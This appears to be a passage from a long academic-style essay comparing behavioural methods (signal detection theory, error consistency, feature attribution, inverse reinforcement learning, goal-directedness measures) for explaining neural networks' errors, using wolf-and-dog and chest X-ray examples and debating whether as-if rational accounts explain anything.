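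Belotti and colleagues explain the result by arguing that language models have no effort to adjust, because each query triggers a fixed computational process. But reasoning models write out intermediate steps before answering, and the length of those steps can vary. The experiment limited this variation by capping output at 2,048 tokens and setting models with adjustable reasoning to "high" effort. Belotti and colleagues do not compare token use with and without the offer of money, so the offer may have increased computation without improving accuracy.

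The result is also ambiguous as a test of costly learning. Equal accuracy is consistent with a fixed capacity if the offer of money raised the stakes. But if the offer was irrelevant to whatever the model's outputs optimise, the stakes never changed and the experiment did not test the theory. Every prompt already asked the model to solve the tasks as accurately as possible, and none of the models received any money.

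When correct answers earn a bonus, a wrong answer and a blank both still earn nothing, so guessing remains the best policy however large the bonus. A penalty for wrong answers, however, changes which response is best, even for a model that cannot improve its knowledge. The result is therefore not evidence against stated penalties either.

Incentives in training change a model's parameters whether or not any text mentions a reward. The X-ray networks received only images, yet their scores shifted with the class weights. A model's errors could therefore reflect the rewards used in its training even if promises of money in its prompts had no effect on them.

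### Computation as a measurable cost

Reasoning models let researchers measure a cost directly, using the length and price of the models' intermediate steps. When Kalai and colleagues asked how many Ds there are in "DEEPSEEK", DeepSeek-V3 answered 2 or 3 in ten trials. The reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 spelled out the word letter by letter and correctly answered 1. This compares two different models, but it suggests that extra computation can improve accuracy.

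At the prices that Belotti and colleagues list, 1,000 output tokens from GPT-5.4 cost 1.5 cents. If a right answer is worth 50 cents to the user, those tokens are worth buying when they raise the chance of a right answer by at least 3 percentage points. If a right answer is worth only 5 cents, the increase must be at least 30 points. But the user pays for the tokens, so the model has no incentive to save them unless its training discouraged long outputs or the prompt includes an instruction to use fewer.

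An experimenter could vary the stated value of a right answer and record accuracy and token use. Suppose that raising the value from 1 point to 10 increased accuracy from 70% to 80% and average reasoning from 500 tokens to 1,500. Under costly learning, the extra 1,000 tokens must cost at least 0.1 points, because otherwise the model would have used them at the lower value. They must also cost at most 1 point, because otherwise it would not have used them at the higher value. Suppose that raising the value again, to 100 points, increased accuracy to 95% with another 1,000 tokens. By the same reasoning, those tokens must cost between 1.5 and 15 points.

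No constant cost per token fits both results. The general model could still fit them if the later tokens had a higher cost, so measuring the cost would make the test stricter, as it did for Wurgaft and colleagues.

*Evidence Integration in Large Language Models* (Kawada and Kellis, 2026) provides some evidence about the cost of checking. In more than ten million trials, the researchers gave twelve models proposed answers from sources such as tools and users. For example, a calculator might return 137 for 4 × 28 + 15, when the correct answer is 127. Checking the last digit would catch an answer of 138, but not 137. The researchers separately measured whether a model could judge a proposed answer when asked to, and whether it adopted that answer when solving the problem.

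In the first setting, models judged proposed answers. Correctly rejecting an answer there did most to prevent its use in the second setting when checking was easiest, which is the direction that an information cost predicts. But on problems with logical constraints, models still adopted 93% to 100% of the proposed answers that they had correctly rejected.

The models also combined evidence poorly. In arithmetic, the nine models that Kawada and Kellis measured gave their own initial answers a weight of between 0.20 and 0.65, where Bayes's rule requires 1. At a weight of 0.4, initial odds of 9 to 1 in favour of an answer shrink to about 2.4 to 1 before the model adds the new evidence. An information cost does not explain this, because the agent in a model with such a cost still applies Bayes's rule to whatever it learns. Kawada and Kellis's central equation has no term for the value of a right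 answer, so it does not predict whether models would check proposed answers more often when mistakes had worse consequences.

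## What does this reading add to other behavioural methods?

Rational inattention is one of several ways to study a model using only its inputs and outputs. The methods retain different parts of this data, so we can use them to answer different questions.

| Method | What it takes in | What it returns | Question |
|---|---|---|---|
| Signal detection theory | Rates of right and wrong labels for two classes | A sensitivity and a threshold | How well does the model separate the classes, and which way does it lean? |
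| Error consistency | Whether two observers are right on each input | A number from −1 to 1 | Do they fail on the same inputs? |
| LIME and SHAP | Scores for one input and altered copies of it | A weight for each part of the input | What drove this prediction? |
| Controlled experiments | Responses to inputs that differ in one respect | The effect of that difference | Does this feature matter? |
| Preference elicitation | Choices between options with no correct answer | A consistency score, or a utility for each option | Do the choices fit stable preferences? |
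| Inverse reinforcement learning | Sequences of situations and actions | A reward function | Which goal would make this behaviour optimal? |
| Rational inattention | Error tables from several networks | Sets of utilities and information costs | Could a cost-benefit trade-off produce these errors? |

An invented example shows how they differ. A network sorts 500 photographs of wolves and 500 of dogs, and it often calls wolves dogs.

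| | Labelled "wolf" | Labelled "dog" |
|---|---|---|
| Wolves | 300 | 200 |
| Dogs | 25 | 475 |

The error has at least three possible causes. The network may be poor at telling the animals apart. Its training loss may have penalised calling a dog a wolf more than the reverse. Or the network may rely on snow to identify wolves, because most of the wolves in its training photographs stood in snow.

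### Sensitivity and bias

The confusion matrix shows that the errors are lopsided. Signal detection theory goes further by splitting them into two parts. It models an observer who receives some amount of evidence for "wolf" from each photograph and gives that label whenever the evidence passes a threshold. In the standard version, the evidence follows one bell curve for wolves and another, equally wide, for dogs. The sensitivity d′ is the distance between the centres of the curves, measured in standard deviations. The criterion *c* is the distance of the threshold from the midpoint between them:

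d′ = z(H) − z(F) and *c* = −½[z(H) + z(F)].

H is the share of wolves labelled "wolf", F is the share of dogs labelled "wolf", and z turns a share into a position on the standard bell curve. With H at 60% and F at 5%, the sensitivity d′ is 1.90 and *c* is 0.70. A positive *c* means the network leans towards "dog". A network with the same sensitivity and no lean would mislabel 17% of the photographs of each animal, making 171 errors in total instead of 225. On this model, the lean accounts for 54 of the errors and limited sensitivity for the other 171.

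Sensitivity roughly corresponds to the economists' signal, and the criterion to their utility. At the threshold, the evidence is e^(d′*c*) times as likely to come from a wolf as from a dog, which here is about 3.7 times. If the two animals are equally common, this threshold is optimal when calling a dog a wolf is 3.7 times as bad as calling a wolf a dog.

NIAS gives only a range for the same ratio, from 0.42 to 12. The upper limit comes from the 300 wolves and 25 dogs labelled "wolf", and the lower limit from the 200 wolves and 475 dogs labelled "dog". Signal detection theory gives a single value because it assumes a shape for the evidence curves, and that assumption may be wrong. *LLMs as Signal Detectors* (2026) fitted the theory to language models and found that the two curves had unequal widths in every model. In the models trained to follow instructions, the ratio of the widths was between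 0.52 and 0.63. If the dog curve were 0.6 times as wide as the wolf curve, the same table would imply a cost ratio of 2.2.

The criterion also can't distinguish unequal error costs from unequal class frequencies. A network trained with equal penalties, but on 3.7 times as many dogs as wolves, would be expected to lean the same way.

Researchers now use this split to study how prompts affect language models. *System Prompts Affect Response Bias More Than Discriminability in LLM Safety* (2026) counts refusing an unsafe request as a hit and refusing a safe one as a false alarm. A prompt that makes a model refuse more requests of both kinds has changed the model's criterion, not its ability to tell the two kinds apart. *Sensitivity or Criterion?* (2026) applies the same formulas to whether a model acts when it should.

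In such studies, researchers usually expect a change in incentives or instructions to move the criterion but not sensitivity. *Represented but misread* (2026) uses this expectation to test the theory. The experimenters reversed the order of the two possible answers, and told the models that 20%, 50% or 80% of the texts came from an AI. Neither change should affect sensitivity. However, *LLMs as Signal Detectors* found that raising the temperature, a setting that makes a model's output more random, changed both sensitivity and criterion.

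A fixed d′ with a moving criterion is what economists call fixed learning, in which the signal stays the same and only its use changes. The economic reading's main addition to signal detection theory is costly learning, which also allows d′ to change with the stakes but limits how it can change.

### From errors to a cost for each confusion

The method most similar to the economic reading comes from research on human and machine vision. *Directional Confusions Reveal Divergent Inductive Biases Through Rate-Distortion Geometry* (Caglar, Mediano and Lin, 2026) infers a hidden cost for every possible confusion from a single confusion matrix. It assumes that the observer keeps the cost of its errors as low as possible for the amount of information it retains. The observer then follows the same choice formula as an agent with a Shannon information cost, with the cost of each confusion in place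 of negative utility. For the wolf table, the method implies that calling a dog a wolf has 1.9 times the cost of calling a wolf a dog.

Like the economic test with free utilities, this approach can fit any table without zeros, so it assumes efficiency and does not test it. Caglar and colleagues say that the costs they infer may not be unique, and they do not claim to recover the true ones. In their simulations with known costs, 31% of the usable runs failed a lenient check that required a correlation of 0.2 between the true costs and the symmetric part of the inferred costs. They rely instead on three summary measures of the trade-off between information and error.

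Their comparison of the raw error tables needs fewer assumptions. People and networks sorted distorted photographs into 16 categories. Where a pair of categories had unbalanced errors, the average difference between the two directions was 14 percentage points for networks and 4 for people. Networks therefore tended to mistake many images of one category for another without making the reverse error, as the wolf classifier does. People showed some imbalance in more pairs (71%, compared with 54% for networks), but this result is less secure because it counts any difference, however small, and so depends on the number of trials.

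### Do two observers miss the same wolves?

An error table doesn't record which photographs a network got wrong. Two networks with identical tables could each miss 200 of the 500 wolves, and these could be the same 200 photographs or two sets with none in common. The economic model would treat the networks as the same agent in either case.

Geirhos, Meding and Wichmann (2020), in *Beyond accuracy*, use error consistency to tell such cases apart. They record only whether each observer was right on each image. If two observers with accuracies p₁ and p₂ made errors independently, they would both be right or both be wrong on a share

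c_exp = p₁p₂ + (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂)

of the images. If c_obs is the share observed, error consistency is

κ = (c_obs − c_exp) / (1 − c_exp).

For the wolf photographs, c_exp is 52%. If the two networks miss the same 200 wolves, κ is 1. If they have no misses in common, they agree on only 100 wolves, and κ is −0.67.

In one experiment, Geirhos and colleagues used images that combined the shape of one object with the texture of another. Error consistency averaged 0.331 between people, but only 0.068 between people and ResNet-50, a standard image classifier. It was 0.711 between ResNet-50 and a network modelled on the primate visual system. Geirhos and colleagues concluded that people and networks probably use different strategies. They regard similar errors as necessary but not sufficient for a shared strategy, since different procedures can produce the same output.

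Later work confirms the gap but casts doubt on smaller differences. *LAION-C* (2025), a benchmark of heavily distorted images, reports consistencies of 0.15 to 0.45 between people and newer models. In *Quantifying Uncertainty in Error Consistency* (2025), Klein, Meyen and colleagues reanalysed results for 52 models. People were still more consistent with each other than with the models, but each model's confidence interval overlapped with those of its neighbours in the ranking. Klein and colleagues recommend at least 1,000 trials and an accuracy of about 75%.

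Accuracy limits how high κ can go. If people recognise 90% of the wolves and the network only 60%, κ can't exceed 0.29, even if the network misses every wolf that people miss. A tilted loss could therefore make a network look unlike people just by making it miss more wolves. *Low-Pass Filtering Improves Behavioral Alignment of Vision Models* (2026) also points out that κ must approach zero as a model's accuracy approaches 100%.

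*More Accurate, Less Human* (2026) shows that κ measures how closely a model's successes follow how difficult the images are for people. A high value for the wolf classifier would suggest that it misses distant or blurred wolves, as people do. A low value might mean that it uses a cue that people ignore, but would not identify the cue.

### Explaining one photograph

Feature attribution can identify which parts of an input affected a network's prediction. LIME, which Marco Tulio Ribeiro, Sameer Singh and Carlos Guestrin introduced in *Why Should I Trust You?* (2016), explains one prediction at a time. For a photograph, it makes copies with different patches hidden and records the network's score for each. It then fits a local surrogate, a weighted sum that predicts the score from which patches are visible, giving more importance to copies closer to the original. The weights in the sum show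 which patches affected the score most.

Ribeiro and colleagues tested LIME on a deliberately bad classifier of wolves and huskies. They trained the classifier on 20 photographs in which every wolf stood in snow and no husky did. Of 27 students who saw some of its predictions, 10 trusted it and 12 mentioned snow as a possible cue. After they saw LIME's explanations, 3 trusted the classifier and 25 mentioned snow.

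SHAP, from Scott Lundberg and Su-In Lee (2017), divides a network's score among features using Shapley values, a rule from game theory. Suppose the network calls a wolf on grass a dog. Its "dog" score is 0.5 when both the animal and the background are hidden, 0.4 with only the animal visible, 0.8 with only the grass visible and 0.7 with both. Revealing the grass adds 0.3 whether it comes first or second, so the grass gets 0.3. Revealing the animal lowers the score by 0.1 in either order, so the animal gets −0.1. When the order matters, SHAP averages over all orders. In this example, seeing the animal correctly lowered the "dog" score, and the grass caused the error.

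If a tilted loss raised all four scores by the same amount, neither feature's SHAP share would change, because the increase would go into the baseline. But SHAP cannot show why the baseline is high. Covering parts of a photograph also creates images unlike any in training, so some changes in score may come from the covering itself.

Pattanayak and Krishnamurthy state that the utility function in their model also encodes the importance of image features. However, the function assigns values only to pairs of true and predicted classes, so it can't distinguish a network that uses snow in an image from one that uses fur.

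### Changing one thing at a time

An engineer who suspects snow can first split the error table by background.

| | Labelled "wolf" | Labelled "dog" | d′ | *c* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| On snow | 225 wolves, 20 dogs | 25 wolves, 30 dogs | 1.54 | −0.51 |
| On grass | 75 wolves, 5 dogs | 175 wolves, 445 dogs | 1.76 | 1.41 |

The network misses 10% of wolves on snow and 70% of wolves on grass. It is biased towards "wolf" on snow and strongly biased towards "dog" on grass. Its sensitivity on either background is below the overall 1.90, because part of its apparent ability to recognise wolves came from recognising snow.

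The economic model can use the same split. But wolves on grass may differ in other ways, such as being further from the camera. Pasting the same wolves onto both backgrounds would remove that doubt.

Psychologists' experiments on people follow the same logic, and researchers have adapted many of them for language models. *Behavioral Economics of AI* (Bini, Cong and colleagues, 2026) tested models on 16 classic questions, ten about beliefs and six about preferences. Newer and larger models answered the belief questions more rationally. Gemini 1.5 Pro got all ten right, while Gemini 1.0 Pro got two. On the preference questions, newer and larger models gave answers closer to typical human ones, which often violate expected utility theory. The models tested are now several generations old, and their training data may have included the questions. Still, the result suggests that a single rationality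 score can hide opposite trends in judging what is true and in choosing between outcomes.

*Rationality Check! Benchmarking the Rationality of Large Language Models* (Zhou, Wang and colleagues, 2025) uses a broader set of tests, drawn from six fields. Some are reasoning problems with correct answers, and others are questionnaires written for people, such as a scale that measures how much someone enjoys thinking. A language model can score highly on such a questionnaire by describing itself as thoughtful. NIAS avoids this weakness because it uses the labels a model gave.

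### Choices with no right answer

Economists have also inferred preferences from language models' choices. In *The emergence of economic rationality of GPT* (2023), Yiting Chen and colleagues had GPT-3.5 Turbo divide budgets between pairs of options, in decisions about risk, time, other people and food. They tested whether any stable utility function could explain the choices.

Suppose a shopper has 10 dollars. When apples cost 2 dollars and oranges 1 dollar, the shopper buys four apples and two oranges. When the prices are swapped, the shopper buys two apples and four oranges. Each time, the other basket would have cost only 8 dollars, so if the shopper prefers more fruit to less, no stable preference can explain both purchases. A common measure of consistency is the largest fraction of the budgets at which the contradiction disappears, which is 0.8 here. A perfectly consistent shopper scores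 1.

GPT-3.5 Turbo's choices were more consistent than people's and varied less. Reusens, Goethals and Martens (2026), in *LLM Consumer Behavior Theory*, note that such findings were highly sensitive to the wording of the prompts. Their review also describes a 2025 study by Mateusz Cedro and colleagues, which offered models trade-offs such as a discount for a longer wait. In that study, larger and newer models had sharper and more stable preferences.

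Mantas Mazeika and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*, went from testing consistency to estimating utilities. They asked language models which of two described outcomes they preferred, for many pairs, and fitted a utility with some random variation to each outcome. The probability of choosing A over B is then

Φ[(μ_A − μ_B) / √(σ_A² + σ_B²)],

where μ is an outcome's average utility, σ² is its variance and Φ converts a position on the bell curve back into a share. Larger models' choices fitted such utilities better. The arithmetic resembles that of signal detection theory, but no choice counts as an error, so the analyst attributes all the variation to the utilities.

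The main criticism is that such choices shift with the wording. In *Do LLMs Choose Like Humans?*, Sun, Shleifer and Belinkov (2026) had 12 models choose between standard and premium versions of everyday products. On average, the models chose the premium version more than twice as often when the prompt suggested buying for pleasure as when it suggested a practical purchase. Some of these prompts may have told the models something relevant about the buyer. But changing only the payment method, from a bank account to a gift card, also raised premium choices by 36%. It is harder to argue that this change was relevant, since the buyer kept any unspent balance in both cases.

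The choices were not random, however. Doubling the premium product's relative price lowered its share by 15 percentage points, and doubling its relative quality raised it by 44 points. A utility function might describe a model's choices well in one context, but the function's values would not carry over to another.

None of these studies can check choices against the truth, because a choice between apples and oranges has no correct answer. An odd choice may reflect either an unusual preference or a misread prompt. With the wolf classifier, the analyst knows which animal was in each photograph and can use the errors as data. Asking a language model whether it is worse to mistake a wolf for a dog or a dog for a wolf would produce a stated preference, but would not explain the errors of a network trained on a different objective.

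### Rewards behind actions

Inverse reinforcement learning infers a goal from behaviour over time. In *Algorithms for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2000), Andrew Ng and Stuart Russell define the problem as finding a reward function that makes an agent's known actions in each situation optimal. Many reward functions usually qualify, including one that is zero everywhere, so practical methods add a rule for choosing among them.

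Suppose a delivery robot takes a 12-minute road when a 10-minute road is open. If the analyst assumes that the robot has accurate information about both roads, the longer one must offer something worth at least two minutes. But the robot's map may be out of date. Recording each day whether the short road was open would help to distinguish these explanations. If the robot takes the long road equally often on open and blocked days, its behaviour gives no evidence that it has information about the blockage.

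Basic versions of the method assume that the agent knows its situation. An agent that knew it was looking at a wolf, and always chose the best label, would sometimes answer "wolf" and sometimes "dog" only if it were indifferent between them. Many versions therefore allow random errors, with the probability of an action proportional to the exponential of its reward. Such a model can also describe the wolf table, but it leads to a different conclusion about the costs.

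| Assumption about the errors | How much worse it is to call a dog a wolf than a wolf a dog |
|---|---|
| The labels make the best use of an unknown signal (NIAS) | 0.42 to 12 times |
| Two equally wide bell curves and an optimal threshold (signal detection theory) | 3.7 times |
| The best signal at a Shannon information cost | 1.9 times |
| Knowledge of the true class, with random errors in choosing (inverse reinforcement learning) | 7.3 times |

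All four answers come from the same table. Reporting only one of the last three means assuming an account of where the errors come from, which the table alone can't confirm. NIAS assumes less, and the range of ratios it allows includes 1, so the table doesn't prove that the loss is asymmetric.

### Retraining the wolf classifier

Retraining a network with a different loss provides evidence unavailable from a single table. Suppose the engineer finds that the original loss penalised calling a dog a wolf 3.7 times as heavily as the reverse, and trains the same design again with equal penalties. The new network labels 85% of the dogs and 85% of the wolves correctly. Its criterion is zero, so the lean has gone, as expected if the loss caused it. The remaining 150 errors reflect limited sensitivity. But d′ has also risen, from 1.90 to 2.07, and signal detection theory does not explain why.

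The economic tests address this change, but the labels alone are too coarse for them to detect much. Under the original loss function, the new network's labels would give a loss of 356, compared with 294 for the old network's labels, so the better signal looks worse. Signal detection theory predicts how the new network would perform at any threshold. At the best threshold for the original loss function, its signal would give a loss of only 261. A fixed capacity therefore can't explain why the original training failed to produce this better signal.

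As with the X-ray networks, whether costly learning fits depends on the scale of the losses. With the losses unscaled, it fails too. The better signal would have reduced the original loss by 33, so its extra information cost must be at least 33. With equal penalties, it reduced the loss by only 21 compared with the old signal, so the extra cost can be at most 21. However, the original loss had larger penalties overall. If we scale both losses so that the two penalties in each add up to 2, the first reduction falls to 14, and any extra cost between 14 and 21 fits.

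The new network may also have gained sensitivity by relying more on snow. In test photographs where most wolves stand in snow, that would count as a better signal in both signal detection theory and the economic tests. Testing the network on photographs of the same wolves pasted onto grass would show whether it relies more on snow.

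## Is an as-if rational account an explanation?

Nobody has found a step in a classifier's computation that compares the benefit of a clearer signal with a cost. So even if a network passed every economic test, a critic could object that the cost-benefit account only summarises its errors rather than explaining them. Economists and psychologists have argued over this objection for decades, because they also describe people as optimisers without claiming to know what goes on in their heads.

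### Leaves, forgetting and networks

Milton Friedman gave the economists' standard defence of as-if accounts in *The Methodology of Positive Economics* (1953), where he argued that a theory should be judged by its predictions, not by the realism of its assumptions. One of his examples was the hypothesis that leaves grow on a tree as if each one were trying to get as much sunlight as possible. Leaves don't try to do anything, but the hypothesis correctly predicts that they will be denser on the sunny side.

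Friedman still thought some successful as-if accounts were better than others. He preferred the rival hypothesis that sunlight helps leaves to grow, because it belongs to a more general theory with more implications that observation could contradict. By this standard, the economic account of a network has to be judged against accounts of training based on noisy gradients, which also make predictions about batch sizes and learning rates.

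Psychologists have a related defence. In *Vision* (1982), David Marr distinguished the problem a system solves from the procedure it uses and the physical parts that carry out the procedure. Rational inattention describes only the problem. In *The Adaptive Character of Thought* (1990), John Anderson turned this kind of description into a method called rational analysis. The analyst states a goal, describes the environment, works out the best behaviour with few assumptions about mental limits, and compares it with what people do.

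Anderson and Lael Schooler applied the method to forgetting in 1991. They counted words in newspaper headlines and found that the longer a word had been absent, the less likely it was to appear. The decline resembled the way people's recall fades with time, which is what we would expect if people best remember what they are most likely to need. The statistics came from the headlines and not from a memory experiment, so Anderson and Schooler could not adjust them to fit the recall data.

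Falk Lieder and Thomas Griffiths (2020) also took the time and effort of thinking into account in *Resource-rational analysis*. For example, people often estimate a quantity by making a first guess and adjusting it step by step. If each step takes time, it makes sense to stop early, which leaves the estimate too close to the first guess. The bias should therefore grow when time is scarce and shrink when errors matter more. Costly learning is a looser theory because it does not specify a procedure whose steps an analyst could count.

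Caplin and colleagues argue that networks need an as-if account because they are too complex to describe directly. Engineers can explain the simplex method, a standard procedure for optimising a linear objective, by describing its steps. They also understand each component of a modern network, but they can't analyse the whole. Commercial systems include many custom additions as well. Economic models of people similarly leave out eye movements and neurons firing.

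This is a good reason to want a simple description, but it does not favour an economic description over a simple statistical one. Networks are also easier to study than people, because an engineer can read every parameter and repeat the training with one setting changed. The as-if approach is therefore less necessary here than it was for Friedman.

In their 2024 working paper, Caplin and colleagues go somewhat beyond an as-if claim. They suggest that programmers write code that uses the loss to decide how far learning goes, through either the stopping rule or an automated search for the best training settings. An experimenter could check this by fixing the settings and the number of epochs in advance for every loss. If the networks' signals still differed in the same way, the differences would need another explanation.

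### Room to fit anything

In *Bayesian Fundamentalism or Enlightenment?* (2011), Matt Jones and Bradley Love criticised psychologists who treat a rational analysis as complete without an account of the mechanism. They compared this with behaviourism, which also tried to explain behaviour without describing mental processes.

Jeffrey Bowers and Colin Davis objected to the flexibility of Bayesian models in *Bayesian Just-So Stories in Psychology and Neuroscience* (2012). Modellers can choose the prior, the utilities and the link between evidence and truth after seeing the data, so they can make almost any behaviour look optimal. Bowers and Davis also argued that these models rarely predict better than simpler ones without optimisation.

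Griffiths and colleagues replied to Bowers and Davis the same year, arguing that Bayesian modelling is a general framework that no single experiment could refute, but that the particular models built within it can be tested. They also complained that Bowers and Davis had not compared the framework with specific alternatives.

Both sides are partly right about classifiers. The complaint about flexibility is correct when a solver may choose the utilities and costs, as in Pattanayak and Krishnamurthy's main test. In the X-ray experiment, the prior came from the data and the utilities came from the training loss, and the data rejected one of the two models of learning. Caplin and colleagues see that rejection as a sign of the method's power, but they did not compare costly learning with a simpler model, such as one in which heavier class weights impair training.

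Modellers could also revise the theory to fit some of its failures, such as overconfident networks. Caplin and colleagues ask whether future work could model these networks as agents with biased beliefs, or as agents that minimise a distorted version of the loss. Both revisions could fit the same behaviour, so it might be impossible to tell from that behaviour which one was right.

### Goals and faults of reasoning

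In the hospital example, suppose one agent estimates risk accurately and regards missing pneumonia as nine times as bad as a false alarm. It should label a patient "pneumonia" whenever the risk is above 10%. Now suppose a second agent regards the two errors as equally bad but overstates the odds of illness ninefold. It treats a 10% risk, or odds of 1 to 9, as an even chance, so it also switches labels at 10%. The two agents label every patient identically, despite their different beliefs and stakes.

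Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) prove a general version of this problem in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*. They divide an agent into a reward function, which represents its goals, and a planner, which turns those goals into behaviour and contains all the agent's biases. Any reward function fits any behaviour, because the planner could produce that behaviour regardless of the reward.

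The usual remedy is to prefer the simplest explanation, which Armstrong and Mindermann measure by the length of the shortest program that describes it. They show that this does not help. Three absurd explanations are always about as short as any explanation can be:

- The agent has no goals, and its planner is a list of what it does.
- The agent's only goal is to do whatever it does, and it succeeds.
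- The agent's only goal is to avoid doing whatever it does, and it fails every time.

Each of these explanations is only a few lines longer than a description of the behaviour. No explanation can be much shorter than that description, because running its planner on its reward reproduces the behaviour. Reversing both the planner and the reward in any sensible explanation also adds little length. For example, Network A could be an agent that wants to mislabel patients and always picks the label that serves this wish worst.

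Armstrong and Mindermann also argue, less formally, that the explanation people would accept is longer than the absurd ones. It would have to cover, for instance, why an irrelevant number influences what people will pay for chocolate more than what they will pay for wine. They conclude that analysts need assumptions about what counts as reasonable behaviour, which observation alone cannot supply.

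This last step is the weakest. If a planner pursuing a goal produced the behaviour, that planner and goal might also be the shortest description of it. The argument may also prove too much. Anyone can split the history of the universe into laws and starting conditions in equally absurd ways, yet physicists still find useful laws. But neither reply removes the reversed explanation, which is always nearly as short as the original.

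Other researchers avoid the problem by assuming a planner. *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2016) assumes that agents behave optimally. It separates ambiguity that further experiments can remove from ambiguity that none can, such as the scale of the reward, and argues that the second kind is in some ways superficial. *Partial Identifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning For Agents With Non-Exponential Discounting* (2024) starts from any fixed rule that turns rewards into behaviour, so the remaining ambiguity is the set of reward changes that leave behaviour the same. These results show how much analysts can learn once they have a planner, but not how to find one, which was Armstrong and Mindermann's question.

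Knowing the training loss partly answers that question, because the loss identifies the reward function. An analyst who knows that network A's loss weighted errors nine to one has no reason to describe the network as an agent with equal stakes and distorted beliefs. The analyst can also rule out the reversed agent, because reversing the sign of the loss and retraining would produce a very different network. Researchers can seldom run such an experiment on people.

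But the loss alone does not make the theory testable, since for any reward function some planner would produce the observed behaviour. The theory becomes testable by restricting the planner, which in costly learning must use its signal optimally and face the same information cost under every loss. Also, a network trained to minimise a loss need not minimise it on new images, as overconfident networks show. A network resembles Friedman's leaf in that an outside process shaped both, and the as-if account describes the result as though the leaf or the network had chosen it.

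### Does a utility maximiser have a goal?

In economics, calling something a utility maximiser means only that some utility function ranks each choice it makes at least as high as the available alternatives. Having a goal in the everyday sense suggests more, such as finding another route when the usual one is blocked.

The philosopher Daniel Dennett takes a position between the two. He uses the term "intentional stance" for predicting a system's behaviour by attributing beliefs and goals to it, and he considers this justified when it is useful for prediction. A chess player who assumes that a computer will find the best move can often anticipate its move without knowing anything about the program.

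MacDermott, Fox and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Goal-Directedness*, turn Dennett's idea into a number. They take a utility function and consider agents that pursue it with every possible level of skill but otherwise act as randomly as they can. The score is how much better the best-fitting of these agents predicts the observed behaviour than random guessing does. Their example is a mouse that goes towards a piece of cheese 80% of the time and away from it 20% of the time. The best-fitting agent does the same, so the average logarithm of the probability it gives to the mouse's actual move is

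0.8 log 0.8 + 0.2 log 0.2 = −0.50.

Random guessing gives log 0.5 = −0.69, so the mouse scores 0.19. A mouse that always found the cheese would score 0.69, the maximum for one choice between two options.

MacDermott and colleagues intend the measure to cover classification as well. If the true class takes the place of the cheese's position, a classifier that is right 80% of the time on each of two classes also scores 0.19. A program that labelled every X-ray in ChestX-ray14 "clear" without examining it would be right for 98.7% of the images and score about 0.63. A classifier that got every label wrong would score 0.69, because the measure gives consistent failure the same score as consistent success.

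A high score on a single decision therefore doesn't require planning, or even perception. Longer tasks can provide more evidence because the maximum score grows with the number of decisions. Ten choices between two options, for example, allow a score of up to 6.9. But a classifier makes one decision per image, and its label for one image doesn't affect the next image it receives.

The choice of utility function matters even more. MacDermott and colleagues point out that any deterministic system gets the maximum score if the utility function can reward it for its own actions. They avoid this by measuring goals over other variables, such as where the mouse ends up. Economic tests with free utilities don't avoid it, because their utilities depend directly on the label the network gives.

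Rajcic and Søgaard (2025), in *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*, argue that no measure of this kind can be objective. They ask whether the mouse wants this piece of cheese, any cheese or just to stop being hungry, and argue that a score only reflects how well a formal model fits the system. The X-ray network raises the same problem. Its training labels came from a computer program, so we could describe its goal as detecting pneumonia or as agreeing with that program. We could distinguish the two descriptions only on images that the program mislabelled.

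The argument is convincing about the choice of goal, but less so about measurement. Once an analyst has fixed the utility function and the set of possible actions, they can test empirically how well the function predicts the network's labels. Even a good fit wouldn't show that this utility function is the network's own.

Evidence from inside a system can add to the case that an as-if rational account explains its behaviour. In *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026) had the language model GPT-OSS-20B move through grid mazes towards a goal square, one step at a time. They trained probes, which are small programs that read information from a network's internal activity. The probes recovered a rough map with the approximate positions of the agent and the goal, as well as plans several steps long. The agent's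 moves were broadly consistent with the recovered map and plans.

A probe may read information that the model doesn't use, so its findings are incomplete evidence of planning. But a one-shot classifier has no later actions to plan for, so we can describe it as maximising utility without suggesting that it pursues anything.

### Telling an explanation from a summary

An account that explains a network's errors should rule out some possible results, whether or not the network has goals. The economic account rules out little unless the analyst fixes the utilities in advance.

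An explanation's parameters should also stay the same when something irrelevant changes. Arghal and colleagues tested their agent on mazes that were reflected, rotated or transposed, or had the start and goal swapped. None of these changes had a statistically significant effect on its performance. A similar test for classifiers would retrain the network from a different random start, or multiply the loss by a constant, and check whether the recovered utilities and costs change. The utilities recovered for VGG16 changed drastically with the learning-rate schedule. The X-ray networks passed NIAC, but that result depends on the units of the loss.

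Arghal and colleagues also found that an irrelevant change to the maze did affect the agent's behaviour. They placed a key in a maze that had no door to unlock. The agent picked up the key in 17% of runs, and 75% of its suboptimal moves were towards the key. In another maze, one of two equally short routes contained a useless key, and the agent collected it in 67% of runs. An analyst could make this behaviour optimal by adding a value for keys to the utility function. But the agent's instructions gave keys no value, and the addition would explain nothing unless it predicted behaviour in other mazes.

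Predicting the effect of an intervention is a harder test. The account has one clear success here: scores shifted with the class weights much as the formula predicted. Predictions for new settings are less secure, even when the analyst knows the goal. Bellot, Richens and Everitt (2025), in *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour*, give the example of a medical AI that has learned exactly how often each of two treatments works. Treatment 1 helps 60% of patients and treatment 0 helps 40%, so the AI chooses treatment 1. Then it has to treat patients who also take a drug that fixes their blood pressure.

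The two treatments' success rates among these patients depend on cause and effect, and two different causal models fit everything observed so far.

| | Treatment 0 helps | Treatment 1 helps |
|---|---|---|
| Original patients, both models | 40% | 60% |
| Patients on the drug, first model | 20% | 80% |
| Patients on the drug, second model | 80% | 40% |

The AI will keep choosing treatment 1 if its choices follow the first model and switch if they follow the second, but an observer can't tell from its past behaviour which model it follows. The data imply only that, among patients on the drug, treatment 1 is somewhere between 40 percentage points worse and 80 points better. Bellot and colleagues derive the exact conditions under which an observer can rule out a decision in a new setting. In other cases, the observer needs information about the AI's model of the world beyond what its behaviour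 has shown.

### When pneumonia becomes rarer

Changing how common the classes are, which engineers call label shift, is a simpler intervention with a definite prediction. Suppose the hospital starts to X-ray many more healthy people, so that 4% of its patients have pneumonia instead of 20%, but the images within each class look the same as before. Network A's parameters are fixed, so it still labels 90% of ill patients and 52.5% of healthy patients "pneumonia".

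| Per 1,000 X-rays | 20% of patients ill | 4% of patients ill |
|---|---|---|
| Labelled "pneumonia" | 180 ill, 420 healthy (30% ill) | 36 ill, 504 healthy (6.7% ill) |
| Labelled "clear" | 20 ill, 380 healthy (5% ill) | 4 ill, 456 healthy (0.9% ill) |
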